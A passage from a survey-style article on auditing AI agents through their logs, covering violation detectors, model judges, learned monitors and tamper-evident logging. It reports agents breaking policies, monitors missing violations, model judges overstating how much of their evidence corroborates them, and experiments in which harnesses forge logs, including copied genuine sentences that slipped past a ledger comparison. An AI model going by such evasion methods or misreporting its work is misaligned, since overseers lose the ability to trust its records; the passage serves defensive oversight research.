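The effect in customer service, where detection rose from 18% to 60%, is therefore much larger than the pooled figures suggest. But 60% is still well below the 79% that the first version estimated for the same benchmark, so records that should in theory make a violation checkable evidently don't always do so in practice. Even without the new records, pooled detection differs between the versions (42.2% and 63.6%), although detection on τ³-bench was nearly the same in both. Most of that difference must come from AgentDojo, the only other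 large group of runs.

The experiment changed the records, added promises and edited three sentences of the policy, so the gain reflects both better records and better rules. Some new promises were unavoidable, since a record of the customer's consent has no effect on detection until a rule refers to it.

### Facts that never enter the conversation

The case of the onboarding folder with the restricted headcount document comes from Wu and Gong's benchmark PhantomPolicy. They call such cases policy-invisible violations, because the agent's request, tools and results all look normal and the fact that makes the action a violation is stored elsewhere. In other cases, that fact is that the recipient no longer works with the company, or that the email thread the agent deletes is important.

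PhantomPolicy has 60 risky cases and 60 safe ones. Human reviewers checked all 600 runs by the five models and changed 32 of the labels implied by the case design. They found 304 violations, 286 in the risky cases and 18 in cases designed to be safe. The agents had instructions to be proactive and not ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised the number of violations.

Including the company's general policies in the prompt helped some of the agents. Violations in the risky cases fell from 286 to 122 of 300, but GPT-5.4 nano still committed 51 in its 60 cases, compared with 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The policies restricted some files to the personnel department, but the agents still had no way to look up which ones.

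Wu and Gong then built a checker, Sentinel, that does have this information. It uses a graph of the organization in which people, documents and projects are nodes with labels such as "internal", "personnel only" or "inactive". Their worked example is the summary for a partner firm that draws on a confidential quarterly report. Sentinel permits the two reads and adds each document to a list of sources for the session. When the agent tries to send the email, the check has five phases:

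1. Sentinel translates the call into changes to the graph. Here these are two arrows, one from each document on the list to the recipient, meaning that data flows from one to the other.
2. It makes a temporary copy of the graph.
3. It applies the changes to the copy, leaving the original as it was.
4. It tests the copy against seven rules. The arrow from the partner's document passes. The arrow from the quarterly report fails, because the report is internal and the recipient is outside the company.
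5. It blocks the email.

The same rule about data flows covers the onboarding folder. The headcount document has the label "personnel only", and the new engineer's role is not among the permitted roles. If the graph lacks a fact that a rule needs, the rule's result is "?", and Sentinel requests clarification instead of allowing or blocking the call. It also requests clarification when the agent breaks one of three softer rules, such as the one against deleting important threads.

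For comparison, Wu and Gong tested a filter that receives only content. It searches outgoing messages and visible files for dollar amounts, small percentages and words such as "salary" or "margin".

| Checker | Accuracy | Violating runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-only filter | 68.8% | 122 of 304 | 5 |
| Sentinel | 93.0% | 267 of 304 | 5 |

Each checker raised five false alarms, so Sentinel did better only because it caught violations that the filter missed. The filter is crude, and Wu and Gong don't claim that it matches commercial products. A better text classifier would probably catch more violations, but it still could not tell that a file is restricted when its name and contents are harmless.

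Sentinel missed 37 violations. Of these, 24 were in the risky cases, and in ten of those it asked for clarification. The other 13 were among the 18 violations that agents committed in supposedly safe cases. Sentinel therefore caught 92% of the violations that the benchmark was built around, but only 5 of the 18 that nobody had planned. Eighteen is a small number, but these runs are the closest to a company's situation, where agents break policies in ways that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee.

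### How much the complete graph matters

The 93.0% depends on conditions that few companies could match. Wu and Gong wrote the cases, the graph and the rules themselves, for a single imaginary company. They also made sure that the graph contained every relevant fact. They define the coverage of a graph $W$ for a set of violations $\mathcal V$ as

$$\mathrm{Coverage}(W,\mathcal V)=\frac{|\{v\in\mathcal V: F(v)\subseteq \mathrm{Facts}(W)\}|}{|\mathcal V|},$$

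where $F(v)$ is the set of facts needed to detect violation $v$. In PhantomPolicy, coverage is 1 by construction.

A separate test, scored differently, measured how many violations Sentinel caught after random people and documents were deleted from the graph. With the full graph, it caught every violation. It caught 86.8% on average with 90% of the entries left, and 51.6% with half left. Deleting one frequent outside contact lowered detection by 23 percentage points, while eight of the 26 most relevant entries could each be deleted on their own with no effect. Removing the labels that mark documents and people as internal or external reduced detection to 40%.

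False alarms stayed at zero throughout because Sentinel blocks a call only when it finds a broken rule. Gaps in the graph therefore lead to missed violations, which a company that watched only the alarms would not notice. Coverage limits the share of violations a checker can catch if it needs proof before blocking a call. Wu and Gong argue that this limit applies to any checker, but one that blocked every email to an outsider would catch more violations. It would also stop a lot of legitimate work.

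Wu and Gong consider building such a graph an engineering task, because staff directories, document systems and calendars already hold most of the data. The company would also have to keep the graph's history for later audits.

### Which missing facts a log can supply

Unlike the PhantomPolicy logs, which lack the state of the world, the τ³-bench logs lack structured events. When a customer types "yes, cancel it", the message passes through the harness. The harness can therefore request the confirmation in a structured form and record it in a new log field, which lets the detector distinguish runs that previously looked the same.

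In the onboarding case, the restriction is recorded only in the permission system, so a run with a restricted document and one with an unrestricted document leave the same log. Adding an "audience" field to the log doesn't help if the harness can fill it only from information it already has, because the field will be blank in both runs. The harness could distinguish the runs by looking up each file's permissions and copying them into the log, but this requires access to a second source. Someone also has to know beforehand which facts to look up, and nobody did for the 18 unplanned violations.

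The insurance scheme has the same limit with shell commands. Hua and colleagues discuss an incident from July 2026 in which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol got the path of a user's home directory wrong and deleted the directory's contents. A promise can require approval for that exact command, and the log can show whether the user gave it, but neither shows which files the command will delete. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) describes a similar insurance design that relies on receipts covering an action's effect and the attempt to undo it. These receipts come closer to recording what happened in the world, but according to Hua and colleagues they require separate work for every tool.

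Some cases fall in between, because the detector can use the log to rebuild part of the state that determines whether an action is a violation. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 pairs of office workflows that end in the same action, such as publishing a product update. In one run of each pair the action is a violation, for instance because the required approval is missing, and in the other it is allowed. A language model that saw only the last action flagged 9% of the violations. When it also received the earlier steps and the surrounding context, it flagged 96% and still passed 94% of the allowed runs.

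The low figure is partly due to the design, since Cong and colleagues chose cases in which the last action looks innocent. The high figure, 96%, comes from adding both the earlier steps and context. That context included approval records, access rights and sensitivity labels, which an ordinary log may not have, so readers can't expect 96% from the log alone. Even with the earlier steps, a rule-based guardrail that didn't work out what they implied about the state of the workflow missed 92% of these violations.

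The state of the world can also change without the agent changing it directly. *World of Workflows* (2026) is a benchmark built on business software with 55 automatic workflows and about 4,800 business rules. One workflow lowers an employee's security clearance when they hold more than three assets, such as laptops. An agent can trigger this workflow by assigning an employee two more assets, and the assets the employee already had may then require a higher clearance than the employee now has. The agent's log contains two successful assignments and nothing about the clearance. A copy of the permissions made just before the call would be out of date once the workflow ran.

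*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that tries to learn such hidden rules. It checks every proposed action against the policy in code, using a ledger of information about the relevant records. The ledger starts without any hidden rules. If a value turns out to have changed with no visible cause, a language model guesses which earlier action was responsible, tests the guess in a fresh copy of the environment, and adds the rule only if the evidence supports it. On *World of Workflows*, the share of tasks that agents completed safely was 5 to 15 percentage points higher with this harness than with the best rival method for improving a harness.

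That result measures how well agents avoid violations. Gao and colleagues did not test whether the learned rules help someone who reads the log afterwards. In principle they could, because a reader who knows the clearance rule and how many assets the employee already had can work out from the two assignments that the clearance must have dropped. If the company keeps a change history for its business software, that history would show the drop directly.

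## Learned monitors and language models as readers of transcripts

Detecting violations of content-semantic policies requires a reader that can interpret text. For example, an airline may forbid its support agent to make exceptions for customers who plead or insist. The reader then has to recognize an attempt at persuasion and decide whether the agent gave in. People can do this for a few hundred transcripts. For larger numbers, researchers and companies use language models as judges or train smaller models to detect warning signs.

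### Reading logs to check a benchmark

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for this kind of reading. Analysts first decide what they want to learn, because this determines which errors matter. Someone looking for deleted databases can accept false alarms, since there will be few alarms and people can check each one. The analysts then confirm that the log contains everything the question depends on, such as the agent's full instructions. Next they write a rubric, a step-by-step procedure in ordinary language for labeling a run. They refine it on sample transcripts and compare its labels with human labels on fresh ones. Finally, they measure how the labels relate to the outcomes of the runs.

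The team tried this on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. One rubric separates giving in to pressure from unrelated errors. The judge identifies the policy that applies, then checks that the customer pressed for something the policy forbids and that the agent then granted it. If the agent cancels a flight by mistake before any pressure, or cancels the wrong reservation, the judge labels the case "no match". Such errors can still violate the policy, so "no match" doesn't mean the agent complied. On 13 tasks with a pushy customer, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their benchmark scores were roughly equal.

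Reading the logs also showed that the benchmark itself caused many of the agents' failures. Two models read failed runs alongside the policy and the answer key and judged whether the benchmark was at fault, and the team then checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The benchmark's pass^5 score estimates how often an agent would succeed at a task in all of five attempts. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the average for 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the faulty ones. Some increase was inevitable because the team had started by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed.

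Against the hand-checked list, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks and wrongly flagged 12 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and wrongly flagged nine. These detection rates may be too high, since the hand check started from the models' output. An Amazon team that had validated the same tasks by hand agreed with the list on only 41 of the 50. None of these figures measures the error rate of the persuasion rubric, which is used to judge something different.

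### How often model judges are wrong

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model can be a good judge even if it is an unreliable agent, because looking for one behavior in a text is easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. The evidence supports this best for narrow questions. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of boundary violations by coding agents, model judges agreed well with people on specific checks, such as those on file reading and resource use. They struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions overall, which required tracking every action in a long log.

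Giving the judge the relevant facts and testing it beforehand seems to help. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested several judges on 60 dialogues that people had labeled for lies. The labels from the chosen judge, GPT-5.1, matched the human consensus 92.8% of the time, and people rejected 9.3% of the lies it flagged.

Other judges did much worse. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pose as a customer and provoke a flight-booking agent into violating policies. Code checked 16 of the 20 policies, and a judge helped check the other four, including whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a change. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested a judge on agents that remember earlier tasks. Hua and colleagues also compared their three labeling models with the human labels alone.

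| Judge and question | Cases | Violations in the reference labels | False alarms | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues: booking policies | 207 | About 42 | 121 | 4 |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*: confidentiality | 855 | 62 | 95 | 1 |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*: authorization | 855 | 64 | 26 | 9 |
| Hua and colleagues: any violation in office tasks | 30 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

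About three-quarters of the alarms in the booking study were false. Mishra and colleagues discovered this and re-scored everything with code. The share of policies that their trained customers could get the agent to break fell only from 60% to 55%, because a single real violation is enough to count a policy as broken. False alarms would have caused a far larger error in an estimate of how often the agent breaks its policies.

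Overall agreement can mislead, as the last row shows. The three models' joint verdict matched the annotators' on 24 of 30 runs but missed four of the five violations. With only five violations, the miss rate is very uncertain, but nothing in the table supports assuming that judges always err in the same direction. A company therefore has to measure both missed violations and false alarms on its own transcripts. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that handle transactions, recommends using the measured miss rate to correct the reported quality figures.

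### One ledger for many policies

Companies often write new policies after their agents have acted, and rereading every stored transcript for each policy is expensive. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tests a cheaper method. One model reads a transcript once, without seeing any policy, and writes a ledger of what the agent did. Later, another model uses only the ledger to check whether the agent complied with each new policy.

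The more successful of the two formats is a chronological account of about 1,100 tokens (word fragments). It lists every action with its targets, amounts, identifiers and outcome, and the writer is told not to judge anything. The other format has seven fixed sections, including the user's explicit constraints and a list of actions that changed something.

The data are 900 recorded runs, 300 from each of three benchmarks. An atomic policy forbids a single action, such as completing a purchase. A compositional policy combines facts, for example by forbidding emails to anyone the user did not mention. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen violating run gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen compliant one, so guessing would give 0.5. "Small" and "large" are the Gemma 4 models with 12 and 31 billion parameters. The last column gives results for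 the small model reading a list of tool calls and identifiers that a script extracted.

| Benchmark and policies | Small model, ledger | Small model, transcript | Large model, transcript | Small model, script's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, atomic | .882 | .881 | .923 | .802 |
| SHADE-Arena, compositional | .777 | .706 | .713 | .624 |
| τ-bench, atomic | .938 | .830 | .929 | .963 |
| τ-bench, compositional | .825 | .823 | .905 | .496 |
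| τ²-bench, atomic | .979 | .971 | .992 | .994 |

The script did well on atomic policies when the log recorded the arguments of tool calls. It had an unfair advantage over the models on τ-bench, because the text they were given omitted the tool calls of half the runs. Its list was useless on τ-bench's compositional policies, partly because the list left out the user's messages.

Most of the ledger's advantage on SHADE-Arena's compositional policies came from the policy about unmentioned recipients, where the AUC was .840 with the ledger and .591 with the transcript. At alarm thresholds chosen for a false-positive rate of at most 10%, the small model still missed 40% of compositional violations when reading ledgers, and the large model missed 55% when reading transcripts.

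Checking eight policies on a SHADE-Arena run took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger, including those used to write it, and 240,000 by rereading the transcript. A single check took slightly fewer tokens without a ledger. The saving also depends on policies arriving separately. When the team put ten policies for a calendar agent into one request, rereading was about as accurate as using a ledger and used about as many tokens.

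### Facts that the ledger omits

A ledger can make the evidence easier to use, but it can't add any. In the notation used earlier, the writer applies a second map $W$ to the log $L$. If a violating run $v$ and a compliant run $c$ satisfy

$$W(L(v))=W(L(c)),$$

nobody can tell them apart from the ledger, even if their original logs differ. One fixed-section ledger reduced ten purchases to a single line and lost an amount that a spending limit depended on. Someone who later introduces that limit can't check it from the ledger. The reader model still returns a score, so the gap may not be obvious.

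Nagarajan and colleagues examined 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file. The chronological ledgers kept that detail with the action in 71% of cases, and the fixed-section ledgers in 30%. Some ledgers also didn't record who had acted. In τ²-bench, customers can change settings on their own phones, and the policy restricts only the agent. In 14 compliant runs, the ledger recorded that roaming had been switched on or off but not that the customer had done it, and the reader model wrongly flagged 12 of these runs. It flagged none of the other 247 compliant runs.

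Ledgers also did worse when the evidence was in long file contents or command outputs. On a benchmark of agents that operate a computer, the AUC was .770 with the ledger and .896 with the transcript. On two policies that required judging the content of messages or whether the user had requested an action, the AUC was .127 lower with the ledger. A company most needs a model as a reader for these policies, so it should keep the original transcripts.

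### An automaton learned from recorded runs

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor to warn that a run is about to fail. The method needs only recorded runs and their final grades, and also produces a finite automaton that people can inspect.

The method turns each step into a record of the tool, arguments, result and other details. A neural network assigns the step to one of 16 or 32 event types, which it learns while another network learns to predict failure. These types have no predefined meaning. For a warning horizon of $H$ steps, the training label after step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps is

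$$p_t=1 \quad\text{if the run failed and } T-t\le H,\qquad p_t=0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

To build the automaton, the method arranges all observed event sequences in a tree and merges points with similar failure rates. If $\hat r_u$ and $\hat r_v$ are the rates at two points and $n_u$ and $n_v$ the numbers of observations, it can merge them when

$$|\hat r_u-\hat r_v|\le \sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{2}{0.05}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_u}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_v}}\right)$$

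and the same holds for the points that follow them under the same events. With 100 observations at each point, failure rates of 10% and 35% are close enough to merge. A separate set of runs then supplies each state's risk score.

This score estimates the probability that the run will fail within the next $H$ steps, not the probability that the agent has broken a policy. An agent can break a policy and still complete its task, and the early steps of a failing run count as safe if the failure is more than $H$ steps away.

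The automata had between 5 and 32 states on average and kept about 91% of the neural monitor's AUPRC (area under the precision–recall curve), which measures how well a monitor ranks dangerous moments above safe ones. A language model without special training was much worse at predicting whether a run would fail within three steps, scoring .396 on τ²-bench against .699 for the neural monitor. This prediction is a different skill from recognizing a violation in a finished transcript.

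Huang and colleagues then combined a learned τ²-bench automaton with a written rule that an agent must read something between any two changes. A second, small automaton for the rule tracks whether the agent may make a change, must read first, or has already broken the rule. In one state of the learned automaton, every run had been assigned a risk of .138. The combination split these runs into three groups with risks of .098, .158 and .308. Overall AUPRC rose from .457 to .510, compared with about .07 for a random ranking.

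The gain comes from one trained model on one benchmark. A similar experiment on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, raised AUPRC by less than .02. The rule also relied on the learned event types, which grouped different actions together. In one run, the second "change" was a call to `can_send_mms`, which only checks whether a phone can send picture messages.

The team therefore used the recorded tool calls and replies to audit compliance with five retail rules. They found violations in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark had graded as successful and in 19 of 94 failed ones. In five of those 21 successful runs, the software rejected none of the offending calls.

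### Why a learned automaton can't prove diagnosability

Diagnosability depends on every possible run, including events that the log omits, but an automaton learned from logs contains only recorded events. Log 1 records deletions but not approvals. In an automaton learned from it, approved and unapproved deletions would follow the same path, so the twin-plant test could not be used to check for unapproved deletions.

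Even with better logs, the automaton can leave out possible runs. PrefixGuard sends every event it has not seen in a given state to a default state, which the automaton never leaves. If the missing behavior includes a compliant run with the same log as a violation, the test can wrongly conclude that the violation is diagnosable. The automaton can also contain impossible runs, because merging states joins the beginning of one run to the end of another. The test can then fail because of a pair of runs that could never occur.

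Huang and colleagues deal with impossible runs by checking each reported violation against the original transcript. This works for auditing past runs, but a diagnosability proof also covers future runs. More data makes gaps less likely but does not rule them out, and a new model or tool can change which runs are possible.

A hand-written automaton can be wrong too, but its assumptions are explicit, and a gateway can enforce many of them. For example, if the automaton has no transition for a second deletion, the gateway can block second deletions. A gateway could enforce a learned automaton in the same way if its events correspond to real tool calls, but it would block every legitimate action that was missing from the training runs.

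### Model judges and formal monitors

A formal monitor gives the same verdict to everyone who applies the same rule to the same events. Kekatos and colleagues checked this for their simulated medical evacuations by running MonPoly alongside their own temporal monitor. Over 18 runs, both monitors reported violations at the same six points and took only microseconds per event. Reproducible verdicts matter when they determine who gets paid, because the losing side can rerun the check. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a monitor's verdict covers only the properties and events someone has specified. The generic rules' poor results on R-Judge show how much a specification can leave out.

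Model judges can also be consistent but wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), judges on τ²-bench repeated their own verdicts 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's grades only 56.2% of the time. Some of this disagreement may come from the benchmark's grades, since an agent can get a perfect grade while breaking procedural rules.

Agreement between closely related judge models is weak evidence that they are right. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), several models looked for the step at which a run went wrong. Two GPT-6 judges gave the same answer on 52 of 57 runs, while no pair from different model lines agreed on more than 21. A judge may also share the agent's mistake if both relied on the same outdated document, so *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends giving the judge evidence that the agent did not use.

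A company can use different methods for different parts of the task. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses a language model to label events and a temporal-logic monitor to check whether their order breaks a rule. Suppose a shop must not ship goods before it confirms payment. The model labels each step that confirms payment or ships goods, and the monitor checks the order of those steps, as it would for approvals and deletions.

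With this division of work, even small models matched or outperformed much larger ones that judged the whole record alone. In controlled tests, language models became less accurate as the relevant events got further apart and the number of rules grew. The monitor doesn't have this difficulty, because it stores a record of whether a payment was confirmed, however long ago that was.

The monitor still depends on correct labels. If the model labels "I'll pay tomorrow" as a confirmed payment, the monitor will approve the shipment. But a person can check that label by reading one message, whereas they may have to read the whole run to check a judge's verdict on it.

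## Whether the log itself is complete and true

Rules and model judges both assume that the log is complete and true. If the harness omits a deletion or records an approval that nobody gave, even a perfect reader can reach the wrong verdict. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) tested whether outsiders notice such errors and what else a company would have to record to expose them.

### Logs that only the harness writes

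Dai and colleagues first audited the source code of 16 open-source agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. None has a tamper-evident log that an outsider can check against something the framework did not write. Three keep an append-only audit log, but a reader still has to trust the program that writes it. In 14 frameworks, the ordinary session record is not durable, or the program rewrites or deletes parts of it in normal operation.

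Language models did the scoring and had to cite a file and line for each score. A model from a second vendor also found no framework that met the standard. Human annotators checked 33 scores for other properties and agreed with 26, but they did not check the scores for this property. The audit covers only the frameworks themselves, and a company may add its own recording around them.

A log can be incomplete without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a harness for coding agents, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model returns several at once, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model again with an explanation, but saves neither the rejected calls nor the explanation. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues found that 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved log, and 19 runs had at least one missing call. Of the missing calls, 21 came from replies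 with several calls and 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept. They could not explain the other two.

These gaps hide attempts but not actual deletions, because the rejected calls never ran. If a model requests a forbidden command, gets a rejection for a formal reason and then requests a harmless command, the log contains only the harmless request. The same problem occurs in Nian and colleagues' example of the agent that rewrote an email after a policy check.

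### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues ran five coding harnesses on 14 bug-fixing tasks to find out what a reader can learn from such logs. Eight tasks recreate failures from production software, such as a "dry run" option that changes data anyway, and six come from a public collection of real bugs. All five harnesses were run with Claude Sonnet 5 (140 runs) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (another 140), and three were also run with GPT-5.5 (84 runs). No run lasted longer than seven minutes.

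Models from three vendors then read the logs, and 33 volunteers did parts of the same work. Readers also received two files from the benchmark, the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code. They had to reconstruct the agent's steps, identify the fault and say whether the agent had fixed it, citing passages as evidence. They were also asked whether someone had altered the log. To test this, a script made altered copies of 115 logs by removing, rewriting or inserting one message in each.

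The table shows the results for the first set of runs, with the likelihood ratio of each reader's alarms in the last column.

| Reader | Identified the fault | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% | 2.0 |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 runs | 37% | 10% | 3.8 |

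The logs were informative, since no model identified the fault in more than 17% of runs when given only the final code. But understanding a run did not enable the models to notice that its log was false. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling false logs from true ones, and it still missed half of the altered logs. Gemini caught more, mainly because it flagged logs more readily, including true ones, so an alarm from it only doubles the odds that a log is false.

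Missing messages were especially hard to notice. In a separate test, Dai and colleagues asked two of the models directly whether each log was faithful, including 14 logs from which the harness had omitted the model's first reply. Claude doubted 7 of these 14 logs and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 faithful ones, so its doubts did not help identify the incomplete logs.

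The team had refined its script until Claude Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably pick the altered copy when it saw both versions side by side, so readers would detect cruder alterations more easily than these.

Readers also overstated how much of their evidence was corroboration, by 18 to 55 percentage points. For every passage they cited, they had to say whether it corroborated the answer or merely repeated what the agent had said. A script then checked the source of each passage. For example, it counted tool output as corroboration, but not the agent's remark that all checks had passed. Claude described 87% of its citations as corroboration, while the script counted 69%. The figures were 94% and 48% for DeepSeek, and 96% and 41% for Gemini. Dai and colleagues predicted that Claude would also overstate its evidence on the GPT-5.5 runs, where the gap was 30 points.

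Even the script's figures are too high, because the harness also records the tool output. Only 16% to 22% of the citations pointed to material from outside the harness. A company that asks a model judge to cite its evidence should therefore check where the cited passages come from instead of relying on the judge's assessment of them.

### What a hash chain proves

A hash chain links each entry to a fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who has kept a recent fingerprint can detect later changes. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a logging method for a machine that an attacker may eventually take over. The method prevents the attacker from reading earlier entries, or from changing or destroying them unnoticed, but it does not protect entries written after the takeover in this way.

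Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the party keeping the log may never have been honest. That party must publish a signed fingerprint of the whole log after each new event. Outside auditors collect these fingerprints and demand proof that the current log still contains everything the earlier fingerprints covered. If no auditor checks, tampering goes unnoticed. Crosby and Wallach arrange the fingerprints in a tree, so proving that one event is in a log of 80 million events takes 3 KB instead of 800 MB. They also point out that whoever submits events to the log can submit garbage.

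On this point, Zhao and colleagues cited an experiment from *Hearsay*, in which Dai and colleagues modified the harness aider to write false logs during 28 runs. In half of the runs, it left out the model's first reply. In the other half, it added a closing paragraph in which the agent supposedly reported that it had rerun all the tests and they had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 logs, because it covered the false text from the start and nobody changed that text afterwards. The experiment illustrates in practice the proof that integrity does not guarantee completeness.

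Signed logs are still useful. A company often has the strongest motive to falsify a log after an accident, when it knows which entries are embarrassing. If an outsider receives a fingerprint of the log every few minutes, anyone falsifying it must do so almost immediately, before knowing what an auditor will ask about. In Hua and colleagues' insurance scheme, a signed checkpoint was enough to expose a provider that had deleted a record. Since most of the 16 frameworks rewrite or delete their session records, even a simple chain with an outside copy of its latest fingerprint would be an improvement.

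Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured what each layer of such protection adds. They tampered with simulated logs of 10,000 events at ten different positions. A hash chain alone exposed every edit and deletion except those of the last event, whose fingerprint no later entry contains. Sealing the events in batches of 100 exposed those changes too. Neither method could expose a company that keeps two consistent logs and shows one to its customer and the other to an auditor. Publishing each batch's fingerprint on a blockchain exposed this, because only one of the logs can match it. There were no false alarms.

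This protection takes little time or money. Recording took a median of 48 microseconds per event, and publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-fee blockchain. But Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no record to seal.

### A ledger kept by a second writer

A harness has to call the model and act on the computer, whatever it writes in its log. In *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues placed a recorder at each of these points. One is a proxy that stores every request to the model and every reply. The other stores each process the agent starts, its exit code (a number indicating whether the process succeeded or failed) and each file the agent changes. Together, they produce a ledger that the harness cannot write to. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025)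 had already recorded model traffic and system events from outside an agent's code. The new step in *Hearsay* is to compare such a ledger systematically with the harness's own log.

Let $A$ be the set of messages, tool calls and tool outputs in the harness's log and $B$ the set in the ledger. The comparison runs in both directions:

$$B\setminus A=\text{omissions},\qquad A\setminus B=\text{additions}.$$

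If the harness rewrites a message, the original appears among the omissions and the new version among the additions. Financial auditors make the same two checks when they ask whether the books include every transaction and whether every recorded transaction took place. The checks don't require a model's judgment, but each log format needs a parsing rule of 15 to 26 lines and, in most cases, a few exemptions for text that the harness legitimately adds.

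The comparison found all 14 missing replies and all 14 invented paragraphs in the 28 logs that passed the hash-chain check. Dai and colleagues then tested the comparison on altered copies of logs from the second and third sets of runs, reading each copy by itself as an auditor would. They later added GPT-5.5 runs for the remaining two harnesses.

| Logs | Alterations found | Unaltered logs flagged |
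|---|---|---|
| Second set, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The first row's false-alarm rate is low partly because the team widened the exemptions after seeing the false alarms. With only the exemptions the team had named beforehand, the comparison flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs. Most of these alarms came from the last tool output of a run, which the harness logs but never sends back to the model. The team then exempted this case for more formats.

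The GPT-5.5 results are stronger evidence because the team fixed every rule and exemption before those runs. The rules raised no false alarms in 84 logs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, at 95% confidence. The rules were strict enough to detect mismatches, since they flagged all 199 unaltered logs when the team compared those logs with the ledger of a different task. One figure in the last row depends on a later correction. The original script misread one harness's database export and found only three of its eight omissions, while a corrected reading found all eight.

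The last column counts only additions and rewrites. The search for omissions also flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, correctly, because of the tool calls that SWE-agent had failed to save.

A script that changes one message at a time is a fairly weak test, so Dai and colleagues gave a language model the rules and the ledger and had it try to insert a false entry into each of 100 logs. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but the 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the run all succeeded. The comparison used sets, which don't record how often an element occurs, so it accepted any number of copies. A harness could, for example, take a true "all tests pass" from early in a run and repeat it after a later change had broken the tests. A revised rule that matched each ledger entry only once caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered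 logs from one harness.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a similar two-way test that counts repetitions from the start and compares the log with the state of the world. The changes between the beginning and end of a run must match, by type and target, the actions that the log lists as executed. If a person approved deleting folder $x$ and the agent deleted folder $y$, the run fails the test, even if the log records that $x$ was successfully deleted. Because the test compares only the beginning and end states, it cannot detect that the agent read a confidential file or made an unlogged change that it later reversed.

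### Actions that neither recorder sees

The ledger needs both recorders because comparing messages fails if the harness gives the model and the log the same false information. Dai and colleagues modified a harness to report failed tests as passed to both the model and the log, so the log matched the model traffic. Checking the exit codes exposed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed and raised no alarm in 14 ordinary runs.

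Having a model read the ledger does not replace such a check. In two of the modified runs, the bug was still there at the end. Claude Sonnet 5 recognized this when given only the harness's log, but when it was also given the ledger, it concluded that the agent had fixed the bug in both runs.

Many policies concern events that neither recorder captures. The agents in the GPT-5.5 runs worked in a closed environment whose only connection was to the model. An agent that sends emails or money also acts on other organizations' computers, and a list of local processes doesn't show what happened there.

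The ledger also cannot verify approvals. When a user types "Yes", the harness passes it to the model as part of a prompt. The comparison ignores prompts because the ledger cannot show who wrote them, so a harness could invent an approval without setting off an alarm. For the rule against unapproved deletions, the ledger can establish that a deletion happened, but evidence of the approval has to come from another source, such as an authorization server.

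When an agent acts on an outside service, that service can be the second writer. In one case that Zhao and colleagues constructed, an agent's signed log lists three emails and verifies correctly, but the mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth email by another route, the log may be missing an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict on that email remains undetermined until another record shows who sent it, so a second writer has to identify the sender as well as the action.

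In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that every service an agent calls should sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. Creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds. By default, a receipt contains only fingerprints of the call's input and output, so the owner can use it to confirm a payment amount in the agent's log but not to recover an amount that the log omits. Actions that involve no outside service produce no receipt, and the operator of the public log could withhold some receipts. The scheme also depends on services choosing to take part, and none had done so when Figuera wrote in May 2026.

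### Dishonest second writers, privacy and cost

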